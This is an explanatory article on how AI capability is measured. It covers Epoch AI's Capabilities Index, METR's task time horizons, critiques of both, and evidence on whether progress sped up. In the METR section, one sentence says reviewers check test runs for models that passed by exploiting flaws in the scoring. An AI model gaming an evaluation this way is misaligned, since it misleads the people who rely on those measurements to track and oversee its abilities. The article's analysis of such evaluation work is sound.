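ln(S/(1 − S)) = a(C − D)

where S is the score as a fraction. If two models take the same test, subtracting one equation from the other removes D and leaves the gap between the models. On the harder test, the left-hand side is 1.95 for GPT-5 and −1.2 for GPT-4. The difference is 3.15, and dividing it by the steepness gives a gap of 1.05. The easier test would give the same answer in theory, but the two scores there differ by only 0.8 percentage points, which is one or two questions on a test as long as GPQA Diamond.

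Suppose an older model took only an old test of difficulty 1 and scored 50%, which puts its capability at 1. GPT-4 scored 86% on the same test, which puts it 0.6 above the older model. The newer test puts GPT-5 1.05 above GPT-4, so GPT-5 is 1.65 above the older model, even though the two have no test in common.

The same reasoning can join two tests that were never in use at the same time. If some models took both a 2019 test and a 2022 test, and others took both the 2022 test and a 2025 test, the 2022 test connects the other two. Each link adds some error, and its reliability depends on the scores of the models that took both tests. A model that scored 99% on the old test and 1% on the new one would be on the flat part of both curves, so its scores would give very little information about how much harder the new test was.

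This problem is worst for the newest benchmarks. Few models do well on them at first, so most of the scores come from the flat bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues therefore think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

### Fitting all the scores at once

In the example, the steepness and one of the difficulties were known from the start. In practice, researchers have to estimate the steepness and difficulty of every benchmark along with the capability of every model. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which looks for the values that make the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores as small as possible in total. They also added a penalty for large values, a technique called regularisation. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula from an earlier version of its index, which used the same approach. The computer minimises

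Σ(predicted score − actual score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) × (ΣC² + ΣD² + Σa²)

where M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, M + 2B − 2 is 253, the number of values that the scores have to determine. The calculation takes a few seconds.

The penalty keeps every estimate finite. If a model failed every task it attempted, lowering its estimated capability would always improve the fit a little, so without the penalty the estimate would fall indefinitely. The penalty prevents this, but it also pulls all the estimates slightly towards zero.

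The "− 2" in the formula reflects two choices that data cannot settle. If the researchers added 10 to every capability and every difficulty, each C − D and each predicted score would stay the same. They could also double every capability and difficulty and halve every steepness without changing any prediction. So they must set the zero point and the size of the unit by convention, as the makers of a temperature scale do. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old set of language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a steepness of 1.

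Gaps between scores can be compared. The gap between GPT-4 (1.60) and GPT-5 (2.65) is nearly twice the gap between GPT-4.5 (2.09) and GPT-5, whatever the units. GPT-5's score is also 66% higher than GPT-4's, but this doesn't mean GPT-5 is 66% more capable, because the percentage would change with a different zero point.

### How fast did the frontier move?

The fit uses no release dates, so it does not assume that newer models are better. Ho and colleagues plotted the estimates against time and found that frontier capability had risen by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). They used only data from 2023 onwards and counted only models that set a record on this scale when they came out. A year of progress was about as large as the step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

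Calculating the rate from only two models can give a different result. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 1.05 units higher, which is about 0.43 units a year. Adding data from before 2023 also lowers the estimate, to 0.42 units a year, though the early data are sparse. On that longer record, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, although to many users the first step seemed larger. Ho and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed the second step less because many notable models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but they warn that the estimates for the early models are especially unreliable.

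The rate of 0.55 does not depend much on any particular benchmark. The researchers repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out a random selection of benchmarks each time, and the median rate was 0.54, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well as the S-shaped curve, and a typical prediction from either missed by about ten percentage points. An error of that size matters little for a trend over several years, but it can easily reverse the order of two closely matched models on a single test.

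They also looked for signs that labs had trained for the tests or reported only their good results. Either practice should make models look more capable on benchmarks that labs publicise than on others. The difference was 0.12 units, equal to about two and a half months of progress, and it was not statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against either practice, because the test compared just 9 benchmarks with 10. It also counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if any of eight labs had ever reported a score on it, which doesn't show that anyone trained for it.

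### Turning capability into time

A capability of 2.65 means little by itself, so Ho and colleagues related their scale to METR's time horizons, which express capability as the length of task that a model can complete. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measures and used the remaining 40% to check it. The result was

time horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

with the time in minutes. The formula gives about four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5. On the logarithm of the time horizon, R² was 0.85, which means that the combined scale accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond scores alone reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models.

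Ho and colleagues state that their central estimate of the trend, 0.55 units a year, "roughly corresponds to a time horizon doubling time of around 5 months", but in a footnote they calculate four months. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the time horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, and a quantity that grows 7.6-fold in a year doubles every 4.1 months. By the same formula, a doubling time of five months would require a trend of 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of the confidence interval.

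The R² is also high partly because both measures rise each year. They would correlate to some extent even if they had little else in common.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the ECI. Instead of fixing one benchmark's difficulty and steepness, it fixes two models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. For any other model,

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet)/(C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

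Ho and colleagues put the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a difference of 0.84. One of their units is therefore worth about 24 ECI points, which puts GPT-4 at 125. The conversion is approximate because their GPT-5 score is for high reasoning effort, whereas *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets GPT-5 at 150 for medium effort. By the formula above, the time horizon doubles with every 0.19 units, or 4.5 points, which still matches fairly well the figure of about five points per doubling that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

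ECI points are easier to understand when converted back into benchmark scores. In Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an ECI of 142. It scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano at high effort, with an ECI three points lower, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

By late 2026 the index drew on 59 benchmarks and covered 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI now adjusts scores before it fits the curve, using

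adjusted score = (S − g)/(m − g)

where g is the score from random guessing and m is the highest score that a perfect model could get. On a four-option test with a sound answer key, a score of 62.5% becomes 50%. The adjustment can be large. The first version of FrontierMath had faults in 43% of its main problems, so m was 57%, and a score of 40% became 70%.

For each benchmark, Epoch AI uses a model's best score across different hosting services and levels of reasoning effort, aiming to capture the upper end of what the model can do. This slightly favors models that evaluators have tested in more ways, since each extra run is another chance of a lucky result.

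In 2026 Epoch AI replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which produces a range of plausible values for each capability. Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, give better-justified estimates of uncertainty as a reason for the change. The curve is the same, but the new model handles errors differently. Under least squares, a five-point miss counted the same whether the expected score was 50% or 99%. Now the expected scatter shrinks near the ends of the curve. Epoch AI sets the standard deviation of a score at

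2s√(p(1 − p))

where p is the expected score and s is a noise level that the fit estimates for each benchmark. If s is 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and only 2 points at 99%. Because s can differ between benchmarks, an erratic benchmark also has less influence on the result.

Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for each model except the two anchors, which have no uncertainty because their values are fixed by definition. Each interval shows the uncertainty in a model's position relative to the anchors.

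Adding a harder test lowered scores on the Artificial Analysis index, but it does not lower every model's ECI, because the fit accounts for the test's difficulty. But each update re-estimates everything, so a model's ECI can change even if nobody has retested it. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Barry and Lee, 2026) listed Fable 5.1 at 164. Five weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed it at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. At 13 points a year (equivalent to 0.55 units), a two-point change equals nearly two months of progress, so the order of models this close together is not settled.

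A reader of the launch post questioned whether the index can keep a consistent scale over the long term, as new generations of tests replace old ones. This has not yet been shown, because the index leaves out models from before 2023. The paper partly addresses the concern with a fit that includes earlier models. The results were similar, with a slower average rate, but the fit added only about 100 scores.

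### Do the benchmarks measure one ability?

The method assigns each model one number, which works well only if the tests largely measure the same thing. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmark rankings, which suggests that the tests do. The median was 0.79 within a category, not much higher than the 0.68 across categories (Epoch AI's notes on its data swap these two figures, presumably by mistake).

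Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated rankings would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median correlation over many pairs is more reliable than the correlation for any one pair.

The larger problem is the one raised earlier: the models come from different years, and newer ones do better on nearly any test. Suppose that skill at mathematics and skill at coding are completely unrelated among models released on the same day, but that labs improve both by 0.55 units a year. The correlation between the two skills is then

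r = V/(V + W)

where V is the variance that comes from differences in release date and W is the variance among models of the same date. Let models of the same date differ with a standard deviation of 0.3 units. If the releases are spread evenly over three years, V is 0.227 and W is 0.09, so r is 0.72. If they all fall within six months, r is 0.07. The longer period produces a correlation about as high as Epoch AI's median without any common ability.

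In an example from Epoch AI, the models with METR time horizons ranged from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, while Fiction.liveBench, a test of reading long stories, covered only models released since December 2024. A lower correlation for Fiction.liveBench might simply reflect the shorter period.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to scores by release date and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the share of variation explained by a single factor fell from 90% to 77%.

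Dates therefore explain part of the agreement, but apparently not most of it. The rest need not reflect a single ability, because subtracting the trend over time doesn't remove differences in model size, which may explain some of it. The figures are also imprecise because there are only 19 models.

### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on a wider set of benchmarks and found that one general component accounted for only about half of the variation in scores. This method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much variation as possible, then repeats this for the variation that remains. The second component was the Claude pattern mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI named "Claudiness". It was barely distinguishable from noise, but the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

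Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from the five most similar models. This tends to make models look more alike than they are, so the general component may be somewhat weaker than it appears.

Ho and colleagues found a similar difference between labs when they compared models' actual scores with the scores predicted from their overall capability. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to interpret images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. The researchers call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks involving images.

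Differences like these can distort the links between tests. Suppose two models both have a general capability of 2.0, but the first has a coding ability of 2.3. Early evaluators run a new coding benchmark only on the first model, which scores 50%. The fit therefore sets the benchmark's difficulty at 2.0, although 2.3 would be right for coding. The second model then scores 29% (with a steepness of 3). From that score alone, the fit would put its capability at 1.7, which is too low by 0.3 units, or more than six months of frontier progress. Using more benchmarks and models from several labs reduces the error, which is presumably why the overall trend barely changed when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random. But the tests in use have shifted from short questions towards agent tasks. If ability at agent tasks grew at a different rate from ability at short questions, adding models from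 more labs would not correct for it.

Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For the first two, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and steepness from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its scores in that field alone. A model needs scores on at least two benchmarks in the field. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had a general ECI of 166, two points above Fable 5.1. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but only 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A buyer who wanted a model for programming would have done better to use the software engineering index than the general one.

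Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude did better in software engineering than their general ECI implied. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both scored within a point of their general ECI in that subject.

Subject-specific versions of the index can compare models but cannot show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at programming. If scores on mathematics benchmarks rise unusually fast, the general fit estimates those benchmarks to be steeper or easier than it otherwise would. A mathematics index that uses the same estimates then rises at roughly the general rate. Epoch AI warns against using these versions to compare long-term trends.

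### Adding people, and more axes

Human scores make a single scale even harder to justify. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and no better than chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale has to rank one benchmark as harder, and that ranking will be wrong for either the people or the models.

A four-axis version of the index, from August 2026, deals with this by giving each test-taker four abilities instead of one. The expected score on a benchmark is

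score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + w₃A₃ + w₄A₄ − d)))

where g is again the score from guessing, A₁ to A₄ are the abilities, w₁ to w₄ are the weights that the benchmark gives them, and d sets how hard it is. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. The fit includes nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts, as if they were additional models.

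The four axes correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. The best models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge, probably between the average person and the experts on abstract puzzles, and about level with a skilled generalist on agent tasks. The science result comes from tests such as GPQA that reward broad recall, so it does not show that models do research better than scientists. The four-axis version was also much better than a one-axis version at predicting scores left out of the fit.

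Estimating extra axes takes more data than anyone has collected. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and the average test-taker had about six scores for estimating four abilities. The problem of arbitrary units also gets worse. With one axis, researchers only have to choose a zero point and a unit, but with four, very different sets of abilities and weights can predict the same scores. At first, repeated runs produced different axes.

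The runs agreed on the axes only after the researchers assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists on every axis and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Both assumptions are plausible, but the second builds some progress into the results. Ho and colleagues had avoided this by leaving out dates. Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agent tasks.

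People also scored higher than the best models on the axis for older question-answering tests, but nobody had run frontier models on the tests that define this axis. The most recent scores on those tests came from models released by mid-2024, many of which already got about 90%. Most of the tests are short and static, so running them on current models would cheaply fill some of the gaps.

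## What does METR's time-horizon trend measure?

Epoch AI had to choose the ECI's zero point and unit by convention, which METR avoids by measuring models in human working time. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It is not how long the model can work on its own. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

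### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One task, which takes people three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest tasks take people about 30 hours.

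METR first times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the models. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so a task that took one person one hour and another person four hours counts as two hours long. For 21 of the original tasks, METR had no usable human times, so its researchers estimated the length.

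Each model then attempts every task about six to eight times with a scaffold, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This is the score curve again, with ln h as the capability and ln t as the difficulty. But here the difficulty comes from human times, whereas the ECI estimates it from the models' own scores.

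As an example, take an invented model that attempts three tasks of each of four lengths, six times each.

| Human time | Successes out of 18 | ln(successes/failures) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16 | 2.08 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 0.69 |
| 4 hours | 6 | −0.69 |
| 16 hours | 2 | −2.08 |

The last column falls by 1.39 whenever the human time quadruples. The natural logarithm of 4 is also 1.39, so β is 1. The column passes zero, which means a 50% chance of success, halfway between one hour and four hours on the logarithmic scale. That is two hours, the model's 50% horizon. For any other probability,

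horizon = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the term in brackets is 1/4, so the horizon is 30 minutes. Real results never lie exactly on the curve, so a computer looks for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a success rate far from 50% on individual two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original estimates. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

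### Why hours, and what they cost

A percentage score depends on how many easy and hard tasks a benchmark includes. Adding easy tasks would raise every model's percentage, but it should have much less effect on the task length at which a model starts to fail. The method can therefore put very different models on one scale. Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2 and 110 minutes for o3, 3,300 times as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency for very different kinds of task, and takes the clear trend as a sign that METR is measuring something real.

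In Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis praised METR's collection of problems but said that measuring difficulty by human time was a flawed premise. Some tasks, such as simple spatial puzzles, are quick for people but hard for models. Still, on METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates.

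Difficulty for models rises unevenly with the time a task takes humans, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for models. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. It was therefore much easier for a model's time horizon to grow from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

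Human completion times are also expensive to collect. A question set needs only an answer key, but Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph* that METR paid $50 to $100 an hour for the longer tasks, plus bonuses. At that rate, the whole set would have cost between $126,000 and $253,000 before bonuses. Nearly half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed and so gave METR no usable completion time. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

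METR can reuse the human times for each new model, but testing a model still takes at least one to two weeks. It involves about 1,000 runs, and reviewers have to look for cases where the model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### Three versions of the trend

| Published | Tasks | Doubling time | Example of a 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | About 7 months since 2019 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 1 hour |
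| January 2026 (version 1.1) | 228 | About 7 months since 2019, or 4.3 months since 2023 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours 20 minutes |
| November 2026 | Longer tasks added | About 3.6 months | Best public models, up to 27 hours |

In the 2025 paper, the exact doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These changes shifted the estimates for the same models. GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days under both versions,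 partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

The figures of 3.6 months and 27 hours come from Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. The 27-hour figure applies to new tasks with checkable answers, so the difference between it and an estimate from version 1.1 should not be read as progress. The doubling times of seven and 3.6 months also don't show by themselves that progress sped up, because the seven-month figure is an average that goes back to 2019.

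### Too few hard tasks

To find where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Version 1.1 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks.

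A single task can change such an estimate a lot. Another invented model, given the same 12 tasks, succeeds in 18, 17, 15 and 9 of the 18 attempts at each length, which gives a fitted horizon of about 16 hours. If it had solved one of the 16-hour tasks in all six runs instead of three, the last count would be 12 and the horizon would double to about 32 hours, twice the length of the longest task. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved an earlier estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20.

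In a March 2026 note, METR showed how much the estimate also depended on the analysis:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours |
| Correction for noise in the human times (very uncertain) | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, the model's horizon falls even though its record improves. The standard curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks, but real models sometimes fail them. The fitted curve has to be shallower to allow for those failures, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. Without the failures, the curve is steeper and reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

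METR had just lowered the standard figure. On March 3, it corrected a fitting mistake that had made the curves too shallow and so inflated the horizons of recent models.

When METR's benchmark saturates, the intervals around its estimates widen because nothing limits the estimates from above. METR's progress report for February 2026 described even the expanded task set as nearly saturated, and in May METR added a warning to its chart that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR intended the longer tasks in the November update to raise that ceiling.

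### Are the tasks too artificial?

Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers, because its tasks differ from real knowledge work. A program scores every task, few tasks punish a single mistake, and the model rarely has to deal with other agents, a changing environment or scarce resources. Kwa and colleagues listed these differences themselves and rated the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors. Witkin points out that no model in their paper succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of those tasks, and thinks there is a strong case for making that the main result.

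The paper responds that models improved at a similar rate on both halves. This is a fair defence of the trend, at least for tasks that a program can score, but not of the horizon lengths in hours. In its January 2026 note on limitations, METR concedes that benchmarks like its own tend to overestimate real-world performance, since labs can train models on anything that a program can grade. Later evidence also supports Witkin on this point. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed only 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks.

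Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. About a third of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplied most of METR's longer tasks, had public solutions. METR later found that leaving out public tasks changed most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5% to 10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. However, METR counted only about 18% of its HCAST tasks as public, so its check may have missed some of the tasks that concerned Witkin.

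### Whose working time?

Witkin's most serious complaint is about the people METR timed to set its human baseline. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks, and had about three successful attempts for each HCAST task. It paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but it also paid bonuses for speed, including one for the fastest time on a task.

A time horizon depends heavily on whose working times it is based on. On a small set of fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. METR therefore compares its horizons to the work of a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. If the same ratio held for its main tasks, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of work for someone who knew the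 code well.

Errors like these affect the trend much less. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would double too, and the doubling time would stay the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reanalysing METR's data. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

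An error that grows with task length would distort the trend more. In version 1.1, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for the original GPT-4 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, or about six and a half doublings. If METR had judged the short tasks correctly but overestimated the long ones by a factor of two, the true number would be five and a half, and the doubling time would be 18% longer. METR can't rule this out, because it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. METR could also have underestimated how long its hardest tasks take a typical professional, if it gave them to its strongest testers. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

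### Is 50% too low a bar?

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, some commentators thought the model had become too capable for the test to measure. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at a 50% success rate, and that requiring 80% or 95% would leave plenty of room for improvement. He considers reliability the central problem with these models.

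METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the 2025 paper, these were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes, about a tenth of its 50% horizon.

The 80% figures are less certain than they look, because METR uses one curve with two parameters for all success rates. Failures on very long tasks can therefore change the estimate for short ones. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve raised the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%. An outside reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concluded instead that METR overstates these horizons by roughly a factor of ten. It argues that METR's figures describe a task of typical difficulty for its length and ignore how much difficulty varies. But METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so it already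 allows for some of that variation.

Nobody can yet give Marcus the 99% figure he asks for. The formula would give the first invented model a 99% horizon of 73 seconds, but 18 attempts at each length are far too few to distinguish a 99% success rate from 95%. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be zero. METR agrees that a 50% horizon can't be used to decide which tasks to hand over to a model, since some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

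### How far does it apply beyond software?

Marcus's other main objection is that the chart covers software tasks, not general intelligence. METR accepts this. When it applied the method to other fields, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. In its note, METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, compared with two hours on the original software tasks.

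Even within software, a task's length does not always predict how well a model will do on it. OpenAI found that the price of the freelance programming jobs in its SWE-Lancer benchmark did not correlate with a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's note, still doesn't know why.

Marcus also suspects that much of the recent improvement came from code interpreters and other tools around the models. Time horizons can't separate the tools' contribution from the model's, because METR always tests a model together with a scaffold. When METR switched to new testing software and reran five models on the original tasks, their horizons moved by up to about a third in either direction. That is small next to the 90-fold rise from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but the models had tools in both setups, so the comparison doesn't show how well they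 would have done without tools.

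## Has AI progress sped up?

Researchers can test whether progress has sped up by looking for a change in slope within one series of measurements, which avoids comparing doubling times from different sets of tasks. By this test, frontier models started improving faster in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, and progress in Anthropic's models probably sped up again from late 2025. The size of each speed-up is much less certain, partly because it depends on the scale used to measure progress.

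### The change in 2024

Epoch AI extended the ECI back to December 2021 to check whether the rate of progress had changed. Frontier capability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The earlier rate is less reliable because the estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. A speedup of that size would, for example, shorten a doubling time of seven months to five.

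The simplest way to find such a break is to fit a line that can bend once:

y = a + bt + c × max(0, t − k)

Here y is capability at time t, k is the date of the break, b is the slope before it and b + c is the slope after it. For the ECI, b is 8, c is 7 and k is April 2024. A computer tries many dates for k, finds the best line for each, and keeps the date with the smallest squared errors.

A line that can bend never fits worse than a straight one, because c can always be zero. A reader of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a post that compared the two kinds of line, objected that the extra parameter could simply make the line hit the last point. One safeguard is to penalise every added parameter, as the Bayesian information criterion does:

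BIC = n ln(E/n) + q ln n

where n is the number of models, E is the total squared error and q is the number of parameters. Lower is better. With 20 models, the bend adds two parameters (c and k) and so raises the BIC by 2 ln 20, or about 6. To earn that back, it has to cut the squared error by at least 26%.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) added a stricter safeguard against overfitting. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to the early part of each series. They measured how badly each curve predicted the following months, with six months as the main test, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that bends only to follow noise predicts poorly, because the noise in earlier data doesn't carry over to later results.

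They did this for four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML. For the first three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other upward-bending curves did about as well on individual measures, so the evidence that progress sped up is much stronger than the evidence about how much it sped up. The researchers also knew when reasoning models had arrived before they decided to split the data that way, which gives the pair of lines an advantage that the test doesn't remove.

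WeirdML showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused their recent training on that kind of work. But the data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a speed-up.

The likely cause is reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, which are the subjects the three accelerating measures mostly cover. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives some evidence of this from inside OpenAI. It reports that the length of real research task that the company's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations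 of METR's chart predicted.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but predicts that growth will slow again once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Once a lab has raised that share from 1% to 50%, it can't make the same increase again, so the computing used for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

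### How a trend can bend by itself

Benchmark scores can start rising faster because labs release models more often, even if no lab is improving any faster. Suppose a lab improves by 12 points a year and releases a model once a year. On an average day, its best public model is six months old, or six points behind the lab's current work. If the lab switches to monthly releases, the average delay falls to half a month, and its best public score gains an extra 5.5 points during the changeover. Epoch AI checked for this effect by drawing a line between successive record-holders and reading off a value for every day, and its main conclusions stayed the same.

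A change of leader can have a similar effect. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a version of this in AI companies' revenue. Combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic came to account for more of the revenue. A capability trend that follows whichever lab is ahead would also speed up if a fast-improving lab overtook a slow-improving one.

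The mix of tests may also have changed. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, just as labs began to release models good at those things. The new benchmarks were on average about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty that Epoch AI applies to large values. If the mix shifted towards the new models' strengths, the index would overstate their general improvement.

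METR's tasks are also of two kinds. The shortest quarter are single small actions, and most of the others require many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on a single action rises from 95% to 97%, its success rate on a task of 20 independent actions rises from 36% (0.95²⁰) to 54% (0.97²⁰). A model that improved at a steady pace would therefore gain slowly on the short tasks and then quickly on the long ones. The trend in METR's scores does steepen at about 25%, the score a model would get by completing all the short tasks and none of the others.

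If this account is right, the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024 because they share a flaw, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The account also fits WeirdML, which is a single benchmark rather than several joined together and shows no change in trend. But the essay describes its evidence as far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks might be steeper for unrelated reasons, and the ECI might have correctly adjusted for that.

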